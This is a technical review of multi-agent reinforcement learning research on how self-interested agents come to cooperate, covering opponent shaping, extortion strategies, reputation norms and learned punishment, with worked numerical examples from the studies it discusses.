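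Oasis needed a lot of computing power for an experiment of its kind. A thousand training iterations took about 3.8 million episodes, and it ran on eight graphics processors and 2,000 ordinary processors for about half a day. Agents trained in fixed teams still did better, so Baker attributes the imperfect teams to the difficulty of learning to form them. In Cleanup and Harvest, sharing rewards at random raised the group's reward, but uncertainty about the sharing made no difference.

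### Paying for influence, and paying one another

Guilt, altruism and random sharing all require a training program that can read every agent's reward. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this requirement by giving an agent a bonus for affecting what others do. The program compares the probabilities of agent B's next actions, given what agent A did, with the average of those probabilities over everything A might have done instead, and gives A a larger bonus the more they differ.

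Suppose A helps half the time, and B helps with probability 0.7 after A has helped and 0.3 after A has not. B then helps with probability 0.5 overall, and the measure that Jaques and colleagues use gives A a bonus of about 0.08. A would get no bonus if B ignored A's choices, and about 0.69 if B played tit-for-tat. But A would also get about 0.08 if the two probabilities were swapped, so that B helped more often after A had refused. A is rewarded for influencing B in either direction, and in this example it earns the same bonus by refusing as by helping. Whether influence leads to cooperation therefore depends on the game, as Jaques and colleagues warn.

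It mostly did in their games. One agent in Cleanup learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so its movements signaled the presence of apples that others could not see. In a later experiment, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and used the predictions to calculate its own bonus, without access to anyone else's reward or network. Jaques and colleagues report that these groups collected more than the agents of Hughes and colleagues, whose best totals they report as 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest. They compared the methods using the best settings they had found for each.

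Agents can also learn to reward one another. In the donation game, A gains by helping if B gives it more than 1 in return, and B gains too if it gives less than 3. In 2020, Yang and colleagues proposed Learning to Incentivize Other learning agents (LIO), a method in which each agent learns how much to reward the others for particular actions. According to Wei and colleagues, LIO achieves a nearly optimal division of labour in social dilemmas. However, the rewards an agent has learned to give can stop working when the payoffs change. If every payoff in the donation game grows tenfold, A loses 10 by helping, so a reward of 1.5 is no longer enough.

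Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) tested this problem in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* by rescaling rewards during training. LIO cooperated well in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the original payoffs but deteriorated when the scale changed. LIO remained effective in only one of their four games. Their own method, DRIVE, does not fix the size of the incentive. An agent that has just done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own recent average and that report, and both agents adjust their training rewards by that difference.

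Under DRIVE, if A keeps exploiting B in the donation game, A reports 3, B replies with −4, and their training rewards swap, giving A −1 and B 3. Helping is then the best choice whatever the partner does and whatever the scale of the rewards. DRIVE maintained cooperation when rewards rose steadily, shrank or changed in steps. It faltered briefly when an oscillating scale came close to zero, leaving almost nothing to learn from.

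The same experiments are not a fair test of inequity aversion, though it seems to fail in them. Altmann and colleagues set β to 0.05, the value that had worked best for Hughes and colleagues. But the agents in that earlier work compared running totals of recent rewards, so 0.05 meant something different there. In the prisoner's dilemma that Altmann and colleagues used, β has to exceed 1/3 before guilt removes the temptation to exploit. Rescaling the rewards doesn't change that threshold, because the exploiter's lead over the other agent grows in proportion.

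### Weights, honest reports and what remains afterwards

A designer normally sets the strength of the motive by trying out values until the group does well. Hughes and colleagues searched over α and β, McKee and colleagues used a penalty twice as strong in the Harvest variant as in Cleanup, and Wei and colleagues changed their fairness setting between games. This is reasonable in a simulation that can run thousands of times, but it means the weights are tuned on the same game that is then used to show cooperation. An agent facing a new dilemma gets no such search. An advantage of Baker's randomised sharing is that its settings stayed the same throughout.

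It is also hard to know what others gain. In the donation game, B's benefit is 3 by definition, but outside a simulation somebody must measure the benefit or ask B about it, and asking gives agents a reason to lie. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that a false reply in DRIVE can penalise an honest agent, and that if nobody follows the protocol, the agents revert to ordinary self-interested learning. The influence bonus requires only visible actions, but it doesn't measure whether the influence benefited anyone.

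Suppose the designer removes the added reward from agents that have learned to help unconditionally. If their training has ended, they keep helping everyone, including agents that exploit them. If they are still learning from their own payoffs, each can raise its average payoff from 2 to 3 by no longer helping, because its partner helps regardless. Cooperation then breaks down, as it does between naive learners.

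Agents that have learned to reciprocate are in a better position, because each loses its partner's help if it stops helping, which gives it a selfish reason to continue. In Baker's two-player game, tit-for-tat makes helping worthwhile whenever the chance of another round is above 50%, and in training that chance was 90%. But Baker tested the agents after training had ended and did not let them keep learning without the shared rewards. Their reciprocity could still erode with further learning, because agents that keep exploring can unlearn how to retaliate, and a partner has no selfish reason to help an agent that never retaliates.

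## Can self-interested agents learn to reciprocate?

An agent, A, that pursues only its own payoff can still have a reason to return favours if its partner, B, is learning. When A returns B's help, B learns that helping raises its own payoff, and B's future help is worth 3 a round to A. Researchers call this opponent shaping, which *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines as acting to manipulate another player's learning and the behaviour that follows. The "opponent" can be any partner, including a friendly one.

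### What a learning-aware agent calculates

A naive learner treats its partner's behaviour as fixed, while a learning-aware agent accounts for how changing its own policy will affect what its partner learns.

In the donation game, suppose B helps with probability q regardless of what A does, and q is currently one half. A helps with probability 0.5 + s/2 after B has helped and 0.5 − s/2 after B has not. The number s is A's responsiveness, or the r that B faces. If s is 0, A ignores B, and if s is 1, A copies B's last move. Over a long game, their average payoffs per round are

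A: 3q − [0.5 + s(q − 0.5)]

B: 3 × [0.5 + s(q − 0.5)] − q.

When q is one half, A gets 1 per round whatever s is, so a naive learner has no reason to become more responsive. But B's payoff changes at the rate 3s − 1 as q rises, so B will learn to help more if s is above one third and less if it is below. A learning-aware agent takes B's learning into account and raises s.

The extra incentive is the product of how much A gains as B helps more (3 − s), how fast B's incentive to help grows with s (3), and the size of B's learning step. At s = 0, it is 9 times the step size. The same calculation gives A no reason to help unconditionally. If A helped more often in both cases, B's incentive would still be 3s − 1, so A would lower its own reward without changing what B learns.

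### LOLA

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, turned this idea into a general training method, LOLA. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the weights of the two agents' policies and V₁ for the first agent's expected total reward. A naive learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent changes θ₁ to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the step that a naive partner would take next to raise its own reward. Since that step depends on θ₁, the LOLA agent can calculate how a change in its own weights would redirect it. The resulting update is the ordinary one plus the product from the example above, taken over all the weights of both agents.

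Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with policies that remember one round. In 50 training runs with exact calculations, LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%, compared with 21% for naive learners. When the agents had to estimate the effects from sampled games, LOLA's figure fell to 66%. The payoffs are those of a donation game in which help costs 1 and is worth 2, with 2 subtracted from every outcome. Adding the 2 back gives these results, on a scale where mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0:

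| Average payoff per round to | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| **A naive learner** | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| **A LOLA agent** | 0.72 | 0.96 |

An agent does better using LOLA whether its partner is a naive learner or another LOLA agent, so self-interest favours adopting it. A naive learner also does better with a LOLA partner than with another naive learner, though it gets less than the LOLA agent. Foerster and colleagues then tested an agent that assumes its partner uses LOLA and anticipates how that partner will learn. Against a LOLA agent, it did slightly worse than a second LOLA agent would, so there was no sign of an arms race in anticipation, at least among methods of this type.

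They also used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour.

These agents could read each other's weights, which would rarely be possible outside a laboratory. When they had to estimate their partner's policy from its behaviour, the share of own-colour coins fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% they would get by collecting coins indiscriminately. LOLA also assumes that its partner is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in turn.

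### Model-free shaping and extortion

LOLA looks only a step or so ahead in its partner's learning. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treats the partner's whole course of learning as a larger game. In each move of this game, the agent chooses a policy for an entire episode of the ordinary game, and the partner learns from that episode before the next move. The agent's reward is the total it earns over 100 such moves. Standard reinforcement learning can train an agent on this larger game without a formula for how the partner learns, although in the simplest games the agent still saw its partner's current policy.

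Against naive learners, the method produced extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation the partner's best response while the extorter takes the larger share. The physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson had shown in 2012 that such strategies exist. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, they proved that a player who remembers only the last round can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' payoffs.

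For example, suppose A and B play a long donation game in which helping costs 1 and gives the other player 3. A helps with probability 0.6 after B has helped, and never otherwise. Each time B helps, A gains 3 and loses an average of 0.6 by helping in return, for a net gain of 2.4. B loses 1 and gets back an average of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, for a net gain of 0.8. A therefore earns three times what B earns, whatever B does. If B always helps, A gets 2.4 per round and B gets 0.8, while both get 0 if B never helps.

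B's best response is to help every time, because a payoff of 0.8 is better than 0. In the earlier condition, B faces an r of 0.6, so helping is worthwhile when d is above about 0.56. A gets more than the 2 it would get from full mutual cooperation, and B gets less. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* describes the strength of extortion by a factor χ, the amount by which the extorter's long-run payoff rises when the partner's rises by 1. Here χ is 3. If A returned help with probability 0.4, A would get 2.6 and B would get 0.2, and χ would be 13. At a probability of 1, χ is also 1 and the strategy is tit-for-tat, as *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes.

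Extortion and reciprocity thus differ only in how much of the gain they leave to the partner. Both teach the partner to help by making the partner's return depend on helping. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortionate programs also outscored generous ones against human players when the game was long and the players knew they faced a computer.

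A partner that does more than adapt could refuse to help, giving up 0.8 a round to deprive the extorter of 2.4. Lu and colleagues note that a partner could in principle overcome extortion this way if it recognised that the extorter can change its policy. Two of their agents learned to cooperate when trained together, and scored higher than a pair of LOLA agents. To achieve this, Lu and colleagues first paired each agent with naive learners, then gradually replaced these with another agent of its own kind. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) presents these results and LOLA's as spontaneous rediscoveries of strategies that game theorists already knew.

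### Advantage Alignment

LOLA has to simulate its partner's learning, and model-free shaping adds a second level of training. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, obtained a similar effect by changing one number in ordinary reinforcement learning. That number is the advantage, which is how much better a round's actions turn out for an agent, counting expected later rewards, than what it gets on average in that situation. Training makes an action more likely when its advantage is positive. For agent A in each round, Duque and colleagues replace it with

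A's advantage now + β × γ × (sum of A's past advantages) × (B's advantage now).

The term on the left is the ordinary one. B's current advantage indicates whether this round's actions are good or bad for B. The sum measures how well A has done so far, with older rounds discounted by a factor γ. β sets the weight of the whole added term. Actions that are good for B become more likely if A has done well. If A has done badly, the sum is negative, so those actions become less likely and actions that harm B become more likely.

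Suppose A and B have each been helping at random half the time. Each then averages 1 per round, so an advantage is the payoff minus 1. Taken alone, A's help has an average advantage of −0.5 for A and 1.5 for B. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives these values for helping in the second round of a game.

| First round | A's advantage then | Modified advantage of helping now |
|---|---|---|
| **Both helped** | 1 | 0.7 |
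| **Only B helped** | 2 | 1.9 |
| **Only A helped** | −2 | −2.9 |
| **Neither helped** | −1 | −1.7 |

Not helping has the same values with the opposite sign. The update therefore makes A more likely to help if B has just helped and less likely if B has not, which is tit-for-tat. When Duque and colleagues trained their agents in 16-round prisoner's dilemmas, the agents consistently learned policies resembling tit-for-tat across ten random seeds.

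A shared reward gives the partner's payoff a fixed weight, but in Advantage Alignment the weight depends on the history and can become negative. Duque and colleagues compared the two methods in a bargaining game over items that the players valued differently. Agents trained on summed rewards did well with each other, but selfish agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other, and agents that always demanded the maximum could not exploit them. One obvious weakness of the formula is that the sum reflects how well A has done but not who was responsible, so in a richer environment A might respond to bad luck by turning against B.

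The largest test was Commons Harvest, a game similar to Harvest, in which seven agents each see only part of their surroundings. Five copies of each trained agent played alongside two exploiters. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and a baseline agent trained to exploit scores 1, Advantage Alignment averaged 1.63 and the next best method 0.94. These scores come from the best of ten training runs, so they don't show how the method usually performs.

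Duque and colleagues also proved that their extra term doesn't move agents away from an equilibrium they have already reached. This keeps good outcomes stable, but two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium, and the term doesn't help them leave it. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) has since applied the method to language models.

### From mutual extortion to cooperation

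Methods that discover extortion also produce cooperation, which may seem strange. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains why in three steps.

Their account begins with a learning-aware agent facing a naive learner. The agent does best by extorting the learner, and training leads it to do so even if it starts out always defecting. Constant defection earns nothing once the learner has also stopped helping, but offering help conditionally can teach the learner to help again.

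When two extorters meet, however, extortion no longer benefits either of them. Suppose both start by helping and afterwards help with probability 0.6 when the other has just helped. Both soon stop helping, and with d at 0.9 each expects about 4.3 over the whole game, compared with 20 if both kept helping. If A raises its probability to 1, its expected total rises to 5.3 and B's to 8.1. If B then does the same, both get 20. Each agent has a selfish reason to extort less, because its help keeps the other helping.

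By itself, this pressure could lead A to help unconditionally, which would earn it 9.2 against the extorter but leave it open to worse exploitation. Training with naive learners counters this, since unconditional help teaches them to take help without returning it. The last step of the explanation is therefore that agents must train in a mixed group. Naive learners move them from constant defection towards extortion, and other learning-aware agents move them from extortion towards cooperation.

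Meulemans and colleagues tested learning-aware agents in a prisoner's dilemma, using exact calculations and 32 random seeds. The agents cooperated after training in a mixed group, but could not escape mutual defection when they trained only with each other. In the second case, no agent observes another one learning, so each has no evidence that a conditional strategy could change its partner's future behaviour.

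The same explanation accounts for LOLA. A LOLA agent simulates its partner taking a few naive learning steps from the partner's current weights. The simulated partner is still learning, but it stays close to the real one, which is another LOLA agent, so both pressures are present. When Meulemans and colleagues increased the number of simulated steps to 20, the simulated partner drifted too far from the real one. The two agents then tried to extort each other and earned little reward. A new naive learner trained against one of the resulting policies was extorted, which confirms that the agents had not simply learned to defect.

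Exact calculations are possible only in very small games, so Meulemans and colleagues also developed COALA-PG, a method that learns from ordinary play. Its agents keep a long record of past episodes, so they can observe how a partner changes. A naive partner usually learns from many games at once, so one action in one game changes it only slightly, but that change carries over into all its later games. COALA-PG adds up these small effects. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same network with the model-free shaping rule of Lu and colleagues, which doesn't weigh these effects correctly, the whole group ended up defecting.

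COALA-PG also worked in a two-player version of Cleanup in which the agents could temporarily freeze each other. Agents trained only with naive partners got those partners to do more than their share of the cleaning. The naive partners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by other methods, partly because there was less freezing. In the mixed group, the learning-aware agents divided the cleaning more evenly among themselves.

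### Learning to recognise a stranger

All these methods build in some special treatment of the partner's learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (February 2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues argue that this may be unnecessary. In their experiments at Google, agents learned to reciprocate through fairly standard training with a wide enough variety of partners.

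The game was a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with donation-game payoffs, in which helping lowered the helper's payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by 2. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy was defined by five randomly drawn probabilities of helping, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had, but its network could use the whole history of the current game to work out what the partner was like and adjust before the game ended. This is in-context learning, in which behaviour changes within a game while the network's weights stay the same.

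Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. One was a standard form of reinforcement learning in which each agent was a naive learner. In the other, a network learned to predict how games would continue, used its predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and favoured the actions that did better in the simulations. On average over ten random seeds, agents trained by either method ended up cooperating with each other.

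They then removed one ingredient at a time:

| Training condition | Result between learning agents |
|---|---|
| **Learning agents and random fixed strategies, identities hidden** | Cooperation |
| **Learning agents only** | Mutual defection |
| **Both kinds of partner, identities revealed** | Mutual defection |

Revealing the identities meant giving the agent either the exact probabilities of its partner's fixed strategy or a signal that its partner was another learner. The agent could then choose a suitable reply without watching its partner, so it didn't need to learn how to adapt. This agrees with Baker's finding that reciprocity did not appear when agents knew exactly who their teammates were. The result with only learning agents is less clear for the prediction-based method. That method normally began with 200,000 recorded games between random fixed strategies, and Weis and colleagues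 also replaced these with random moves, so they changed two things at once.

Playing with random partners taught the agents to test a partner and adapt to it, but it did not show them cooperation by example. With these payoffs, helping is worthwhile only if r exceeds one half, even in a long game. If a random strategy looked only at its partner's last move, its r would be that high in one case out of eight. The agents defected heavily once they recognised a partner that did not respond like tit-for-tat. But an agent that adapts to its partner within the game is responsive, which gives the partner a reason to try to influence it.

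Weis and colleagues tested this explanation in stages. First, they trained an agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to find a good reply to each within a single game. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. Finally, they paired two such extorters and let them keep learning. The prediction-based agents moved to cooperation. Agents trained by the standard method also moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

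The fixed length of the games is another reason for doubt. If both players know that round 100 is the last, Axelrod's backward reasoning implies that they will defect in every round. Weis and colleagues say that for networks as small as theirs, 100 rounds are enough to approximate an endless game. More capable agents might learn to defect near the end, and then in earlier and earlier rounds.

### Tit-for-tat from learned parts

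A more direct approach is for designers to write the reciprocal strategy themselves. In games like Gathering, the agent must first learn how to cooperate and how to defect. Foerster and colleagues describe a method by Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich that trains one policy to cooperate fully and another to defect, then switches between them according to what the partner does. Foerster's group objected that the designers wrote the rule for reciprocating in such methods, which limits how widely it applies. That is a fair point about what the agent has learned, but a designed rule is also easier to inspect and doesn't depend on training going well.

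*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) reviews later variants. In one, by Eccles and colleagues (2019), an agent's reward changes with an estimate of how sociable its partner is. Another, by Jacq and colleagues (2020), mostly prevents exploitation but requires agents to see one another's actions and rewards.

The method that Morri and colleagues propose, dated October 2026, avoids sharing rewards. An agent learns to predict how its partner would respond to each of its possible actions. It then uses its own estimate of future reward twice, once from its own position and once as if it were in the partner's. To cooperate, it maximises

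own value + α × (value it would expect in the partner's place).

In a single round of the donation game with α at 1, suppose A predicts that B will help. If A helps, both positions are worth 2, for a total of 4. If A refuses, its own position is worth 3 and B's is worth −1, for a total of 2. Summing the two agents' rewards would give the same totals, but A obtains them without seeing B's payoff. The agent also learns a second policy that subtracts the partner's value instead of adding it.

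The cooperative policy alone is as easy to exploit as other unconditional helpers. In a prisoner's dilemma that paid each player 3 for mutual cooperation, it averaged 0.7 against a standard selfish learner, which got 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore added a switching rule. The agent keeps a running total of how far its partner's actions fall short of what it expects from a cooperative partner. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent plays its hostile policy for a set number of rounds and then goes back to cooperating.

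With this rule, the agent and the selfish learner together earned 5.99 out of a possible 6 per round, while two selfish learners earned 2. The rule worked whether Morri and colleagues trained the two policies beforehand or the agent learned them during play. Switching helped less in the two-player version of Cleanup. The total reward was 14 for two selfish learners, 16 for a selfish learner with a switching agent, and 18 for a selfish learner with a purely cooperative agent, but results varied too much between runs for these differences to mean much. The main difficulty in Cleanup is dividing the work, and a punished partner can't clean while it is frozen.

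It is debatable whether this agent is still self-interested. It observes only its own reward, but its designers built it to value its partner's position. The method also assumes that the partner's position resembles the agent's own. It still worked when the two players had different numerical payoffs, but they must have the same actions and the same basic incentives, so a buyer could not use it to estimate a seller's interests.

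### Information, scale and exploitation

Many shaping methods need information that strangers wouldn't normally share. Advantage Alignment estimates B's advantage from B's rewards during training. For their bargaining game, Duque and colleagues made each player's values public so that their method wouldn't have an unfair edge over the others. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this requirement by training the learning rule itself. After each match, a network uses the agent's own experience and payoff table to compute how the agent's policy should change. Once trained, the network has no access to the partner's policy, weights or rewards. Lee and colleagues report that the learned rule ranked first in their tournaments, both in overall score and in games against itself.

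That last result is weaker evidence for self-interested cooperation than it appears. When the rule trained against a copy of itself, Lee and colleagues gave each side the average of their two payoffs. In the donation game, helping then raises each side's payoff by 1 whatever the other does, so this part of the training favoured cooperation directly. They did not average payoffs when the rule trained against naive learners and fixed strategies.

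Nearly all of these experiments involve two players and games with only a few possible moves. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) shows that the formula for Advantage Alignment extends easily to more players by adding one term for each partner. But reciprocity gets harder with more players. Morri and colleagues limited their method to two players because it is then clear who defected, and the response can be aimed at that player. If A stops contributing to a shared orchard because B stopped, A also punishes everyone else who uses the orchard.

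Better shaping methods also make agents better at exploiting others. Lu and colleagues found that their agents could exploit both LOLA agents and naive learners. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends shaping to a partner's beliefs. The reward determines whether the agent steers those beliefs towards cooperation, concealment or confusion, though the method was sensitive to its settings in more complex games with hidden roles. Meulemans and colleagues trained agents in mixed groups without telling them whom they faced. These agents cooperated with partners that could shape them in return and extorted those that could not.

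## Do reputation, punishment and imitation spread cooperation through a group of agents?

An agent can shape a partner's behaviour only if they meet repeatedly, and in a large group they may never meet again. If 500 agents pair up at random each round, and each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance that A ever meets B again is about 2%. A's help then hardly affects what B will later do for A, so r is close to 0 and refusing leaves A better off. A has a selfish reason to help only if its conduct towards B changes how the rest of the group treats A.

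Where no such link exists, giving to strangers can die out in training. Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, based their setting on a practice of Plains Indigenous nations, who left surplus goods at effigies called Manitokan for travellers to use. Each quarter of their grid world had its own kind of berry, and agents could leave berries at a central spot. An agent's reward came at the end of an episode and grew steeply with the number of different kinds it had collected, so sharing could have benefited everyone. Over 7,000 episodes, four agents learned to keep their berries and almost stopped leaving any. Selfishness may not be the only reason, because the agents mostly stayed in their own quarters and had little chance to learn how useful a shared store was.

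### How a reputation rule works

In indirect reciprocity, agents help an agent A because they have learned that A helped someone else. After each meeting, an observer labels A good or bad, and A's next partner sees the label before deciding whether to help. Researchers call the labelling rule a social norm. Under the norms below, the label depends on what A did and on whether its partner was labelled good or bad at the time.

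The Stern Judging norm labels A good if it helps a good partner or refuses a bad one, and bad if it does the opposite. If everyone else helps good partners and refuses bad ones, and A's latest act alone decides its label, a good label at d = 0.9 is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to A, and a bad one is worth nothing.

| | A helps | A refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Good partner** | A is good: −1 + 2.7 = 1.7 | A is bad: 0 |
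| **Bad partner** | A is bad: −1 | A is good: 2.7 |

A does best to help good partners and refuse bad ones, which is what everyone else already does, so no agent gains by deviating.

*Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) describes three other well-known norms. The four norms differ only in how they judge an agent that has met a bad partner. The last column uses the numbers above.

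| Norm | A refuses a bad partner | A helps a bad partner | What A gains by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stern Judging** | good | bad | 3.7 |
| **Simple Standing** | good | good | 1 |
| **Shunning** | bad | bad | 1 |
| **Image Scoring** | bad | good | −1.7 |

Image Scoring labels an agent good if it helps and bad if it refuses, even for refusing a bad agent. If A refuses to help B, which has a bad name, A saves 1 but loses help worth 2.7, so A should help B to protect its own label. If every agent reasons this way, agents with bad names get as much help as anyone else, and no agent has a reason to keep a good name.

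Shunning has a different flaw, which is that one accidental bad label can spread. If B is labelled bad by mistake, A refuses to help B and is labelled bad too, then A's next partner refuses A, and so on. An agent can regain a good label only by helping a good partner, and good partners become scarce. Under Stern Judging and Simple Standing, A keeps its good label when it refuses B, so agents can withhold help from defectors and still receive help themselves.

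All of this assumed that everyone else already pays attention to labels. If only a share x of partners do, and the rest always refuse, a good label is worth 3dx, and helping a good partner pays only when

d × x × b > c.

This is the earlier condition with x in place of r, so at d = 0.9 more than 37% of partners must discriminate between good and bad agents before A gains by helping anyone. Untrained agents ignore the labels, and a good norm alone gives them no reason to start using them.

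### What learners do under a fixed norm

Experiments show that cooperation is also hard to start among learning agents. In 2021, Anastassacos and colleagues had Q-learners work out for themselves how to judge others. According to Smit and Santos, cooperation lasted when the team both placed some agents with fixed strategies in the group and had the learners practise against themselves.

In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (2024), Smit and Santos instead fixed the norm and let the agents learn only how to act. They trained 50 Q-learners, 45 in a majority group and 5 in a minority, in a game where one agent at a time decides whether to help another. Each agent could see its partner's label and whether the partner belonged to its own group. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by 10, which lowers the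 required share of discriminating partners to about 11% by the rough condition above. Under Stern Judging, the population learned to cooperate at a high level, and both groups benefited.

Other norms made cooperation unequal. When Smit and Santos applied Stern Judging within groups and Image Scoring between them, some populations still treated everyone fairly, but in many the majority kept the benefits of cooperation to itself. The average rate of helping can therefore be high even when one group gets almost no help. Their longer paper covers all 256 norms that can judge the two kinds of meeting differently. A defecting majority leads the minority to defect as well, even among its own members, but a defecting minority doesn't do the same to the majority, probably because minority agents rarely meet each other. In a population of 45 majority and 5 minority agents, 4 in 49 of a minority agent's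 encounters are with its own group. The longer paper also finds that fewer norms produce fair cooperation among learners than equilibrium analysis alone suggests, and that when help is worth little, some agents must be cooperating at the start.

More recent results are somewhat more hopeful. In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) paired 500 Q-learners at random for single rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The agents learned to cooperate selectively under two reputation norms, Stern Judging and Simple Standing, but ended in mutual defection under the other norms tested. Selective cooperation competed with defection at first, and once enough agents cooperated selectively, the whole population shifted quickly to cooperation.

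Stern Judging reached this tipping point with fewer discriminating agents. This may be because under Simple Standing, an agent that helps everybody always has a good reputation, and its help sustains the defectors. Under Stern Judging, it loses that reputation as soon as it helps a defector.

The learning algorithm mattered too. Chiva Gil found that populations reached the tipping point more easily when updates were partly random, and when the size of an update depended on how often the agent had already tried that action in that situation. Barfuss and Meylahn likewise found that noise helps pairs of learners leave mutual defection. Chiva Gil's results are preliminary and come from a three-page summary of a doctoral project, but they suggest that the learning method, not reputation itself, caused some earlier failures.

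In both projects, a central program assigns the labels and shows them to everyone. Smit and Santos let observers make occasional errors, but no agent can lie about another. Chiva Gil lists gossip, including dishonest gossip, as future work.

### The Reciprocity Gradient

Even under a sound norm, a learning agent gets weak feedback. If A helps B, A loses something immediately but benefits only later, when C helps A because B spoke well of A. By then A has done other things and met other partners, so ordinary trial and error can easily miss the connection between helping B and being helped by C. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a way to calculate that connection.

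In their game, A can help by any amount from 0 to 1, and the recipient then reports on A, also on a scale from 0 to 1. A uses public observations to train one small network to predict how each partner acts and another to predict how that partner reports. A then works backwards through these networks to calculate how a slight change in its own help would alter its later rewards.

Suppose B's report on A rises by 0.8 for each unit of help A gives B, and C gives A 0.9 more units of help for each unit of A's reputation. A's reputation averages two reports, so it rises by half as much as B's report. Each extra unit of help to B then brings A 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36 more units of help from C. If each unit of help received is worth 3, A gains 1.08, slightly more than the 1 A gives up to help B. The method adds up the effects along all such paths, including those that run through several agents' reputations,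 and A changes its policy accordingly. A can use the same calculation to decide what to report about others.

In the hardest test, one learner played among constant defectors and agents that gave more when their own reputation or their partner's was higher. To do well, the learner had to be selective about whom it helped and whom it praised. It reached 99% of the payoff that Lin and colleagues use as their reference for full cooperation. Two standard comparison methods (one scales an agent's reward by its reputation) learned to give almost nothing to anyone. Against partners that used Stern Judging, the new method stayed at 93 to 95% as the group grew from 5 to 30 agents.

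The result fell from 99% to 79% when each agent helped each other agent only once. Groups need reputation most in this case, because direct reciprocity is impossible. The learner still chose carefully whom to help, but it gave the same report about everyone.

The partners in these experiments also had fixed strategies. Lin and colleagues present their agent as a newcomer learning to do well in an established community, and the agent acts out of self-interest. In a prisoner's dilemma with two Stern Judging partners, it learned to discriminate but also exploited partners in good standing. Its reports also serve its own interests, because praise can make a partner more generous. Such an agent would need another reason to report honestly when a false report would benefit it more.

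### Learning to punish, with help from a pointless rule

A group can also punish agents that refuse to cooperate, but its members first have to learn how to punish and what for. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studied this in a world where eight agents at a time searched for berries. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, the berries it ate were worth only 1 point. Berries were plentiful and the poison harmed only the eater, so the foraging itself was not a social dilemma.

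Agents could fire a beam that cost them 20 points and took 35 from the target. Köster and colleagues trained separate populations under three sets of rules:

| Condition | Forbidden berries |
|---|---|
| **No rules** | none |
| **Useful rule** | the poisonous berry |
| **Useful and pointless rule** | the poisonous berry and one harmless berry |

When an agent ate a forbidden berry, the other agents saw it change colour, but it couldn't see its own mark. An agent that punished a marked agent by hitting it gained a net 15 points instead of losing 20.

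Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because by the time it took effect they had eaten many other berries. They did learn under either set of rules, because being punished soon after eating made it much easier to tell which berry was to blame. Even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment, the group eventually earned more than it did without rules.

Adding the pointless rule sped up learning. In the middle of training, groups with both rules earned more than groups with only the useful one, even though their members also punished each other for eating a harmless berry. The difference was statistically significant in three of ten stretches of training, or two after correcting for multiple comparisons.

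Skill at punishing carries over from one rule to another, because agents spot, chase and hit a marked agent in the same way whatever it has eaten, but they have to learn to avoid each colour of forbidden berry separately. With two forbidden berries there were more offenders at first, so agents got more practice at punishing. Once punishment became reliable, agents learned faster which berries to avoid. Later in training, they ate fewer forbidden berries in total than the groups with one rule, even though there were twice as many around.

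Köster and colleagues checked this by copying agents at various stages of training and placing each in an otherwise empty room with a single berry or a marked agent. Agents trained with both rules punished more readily and avoided the poison more. Among the 15 populations with only the useful rule, those that punished more early in training tended to spend less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With both rules the correlation was weaker, at −0.39, and could have been due to chance.

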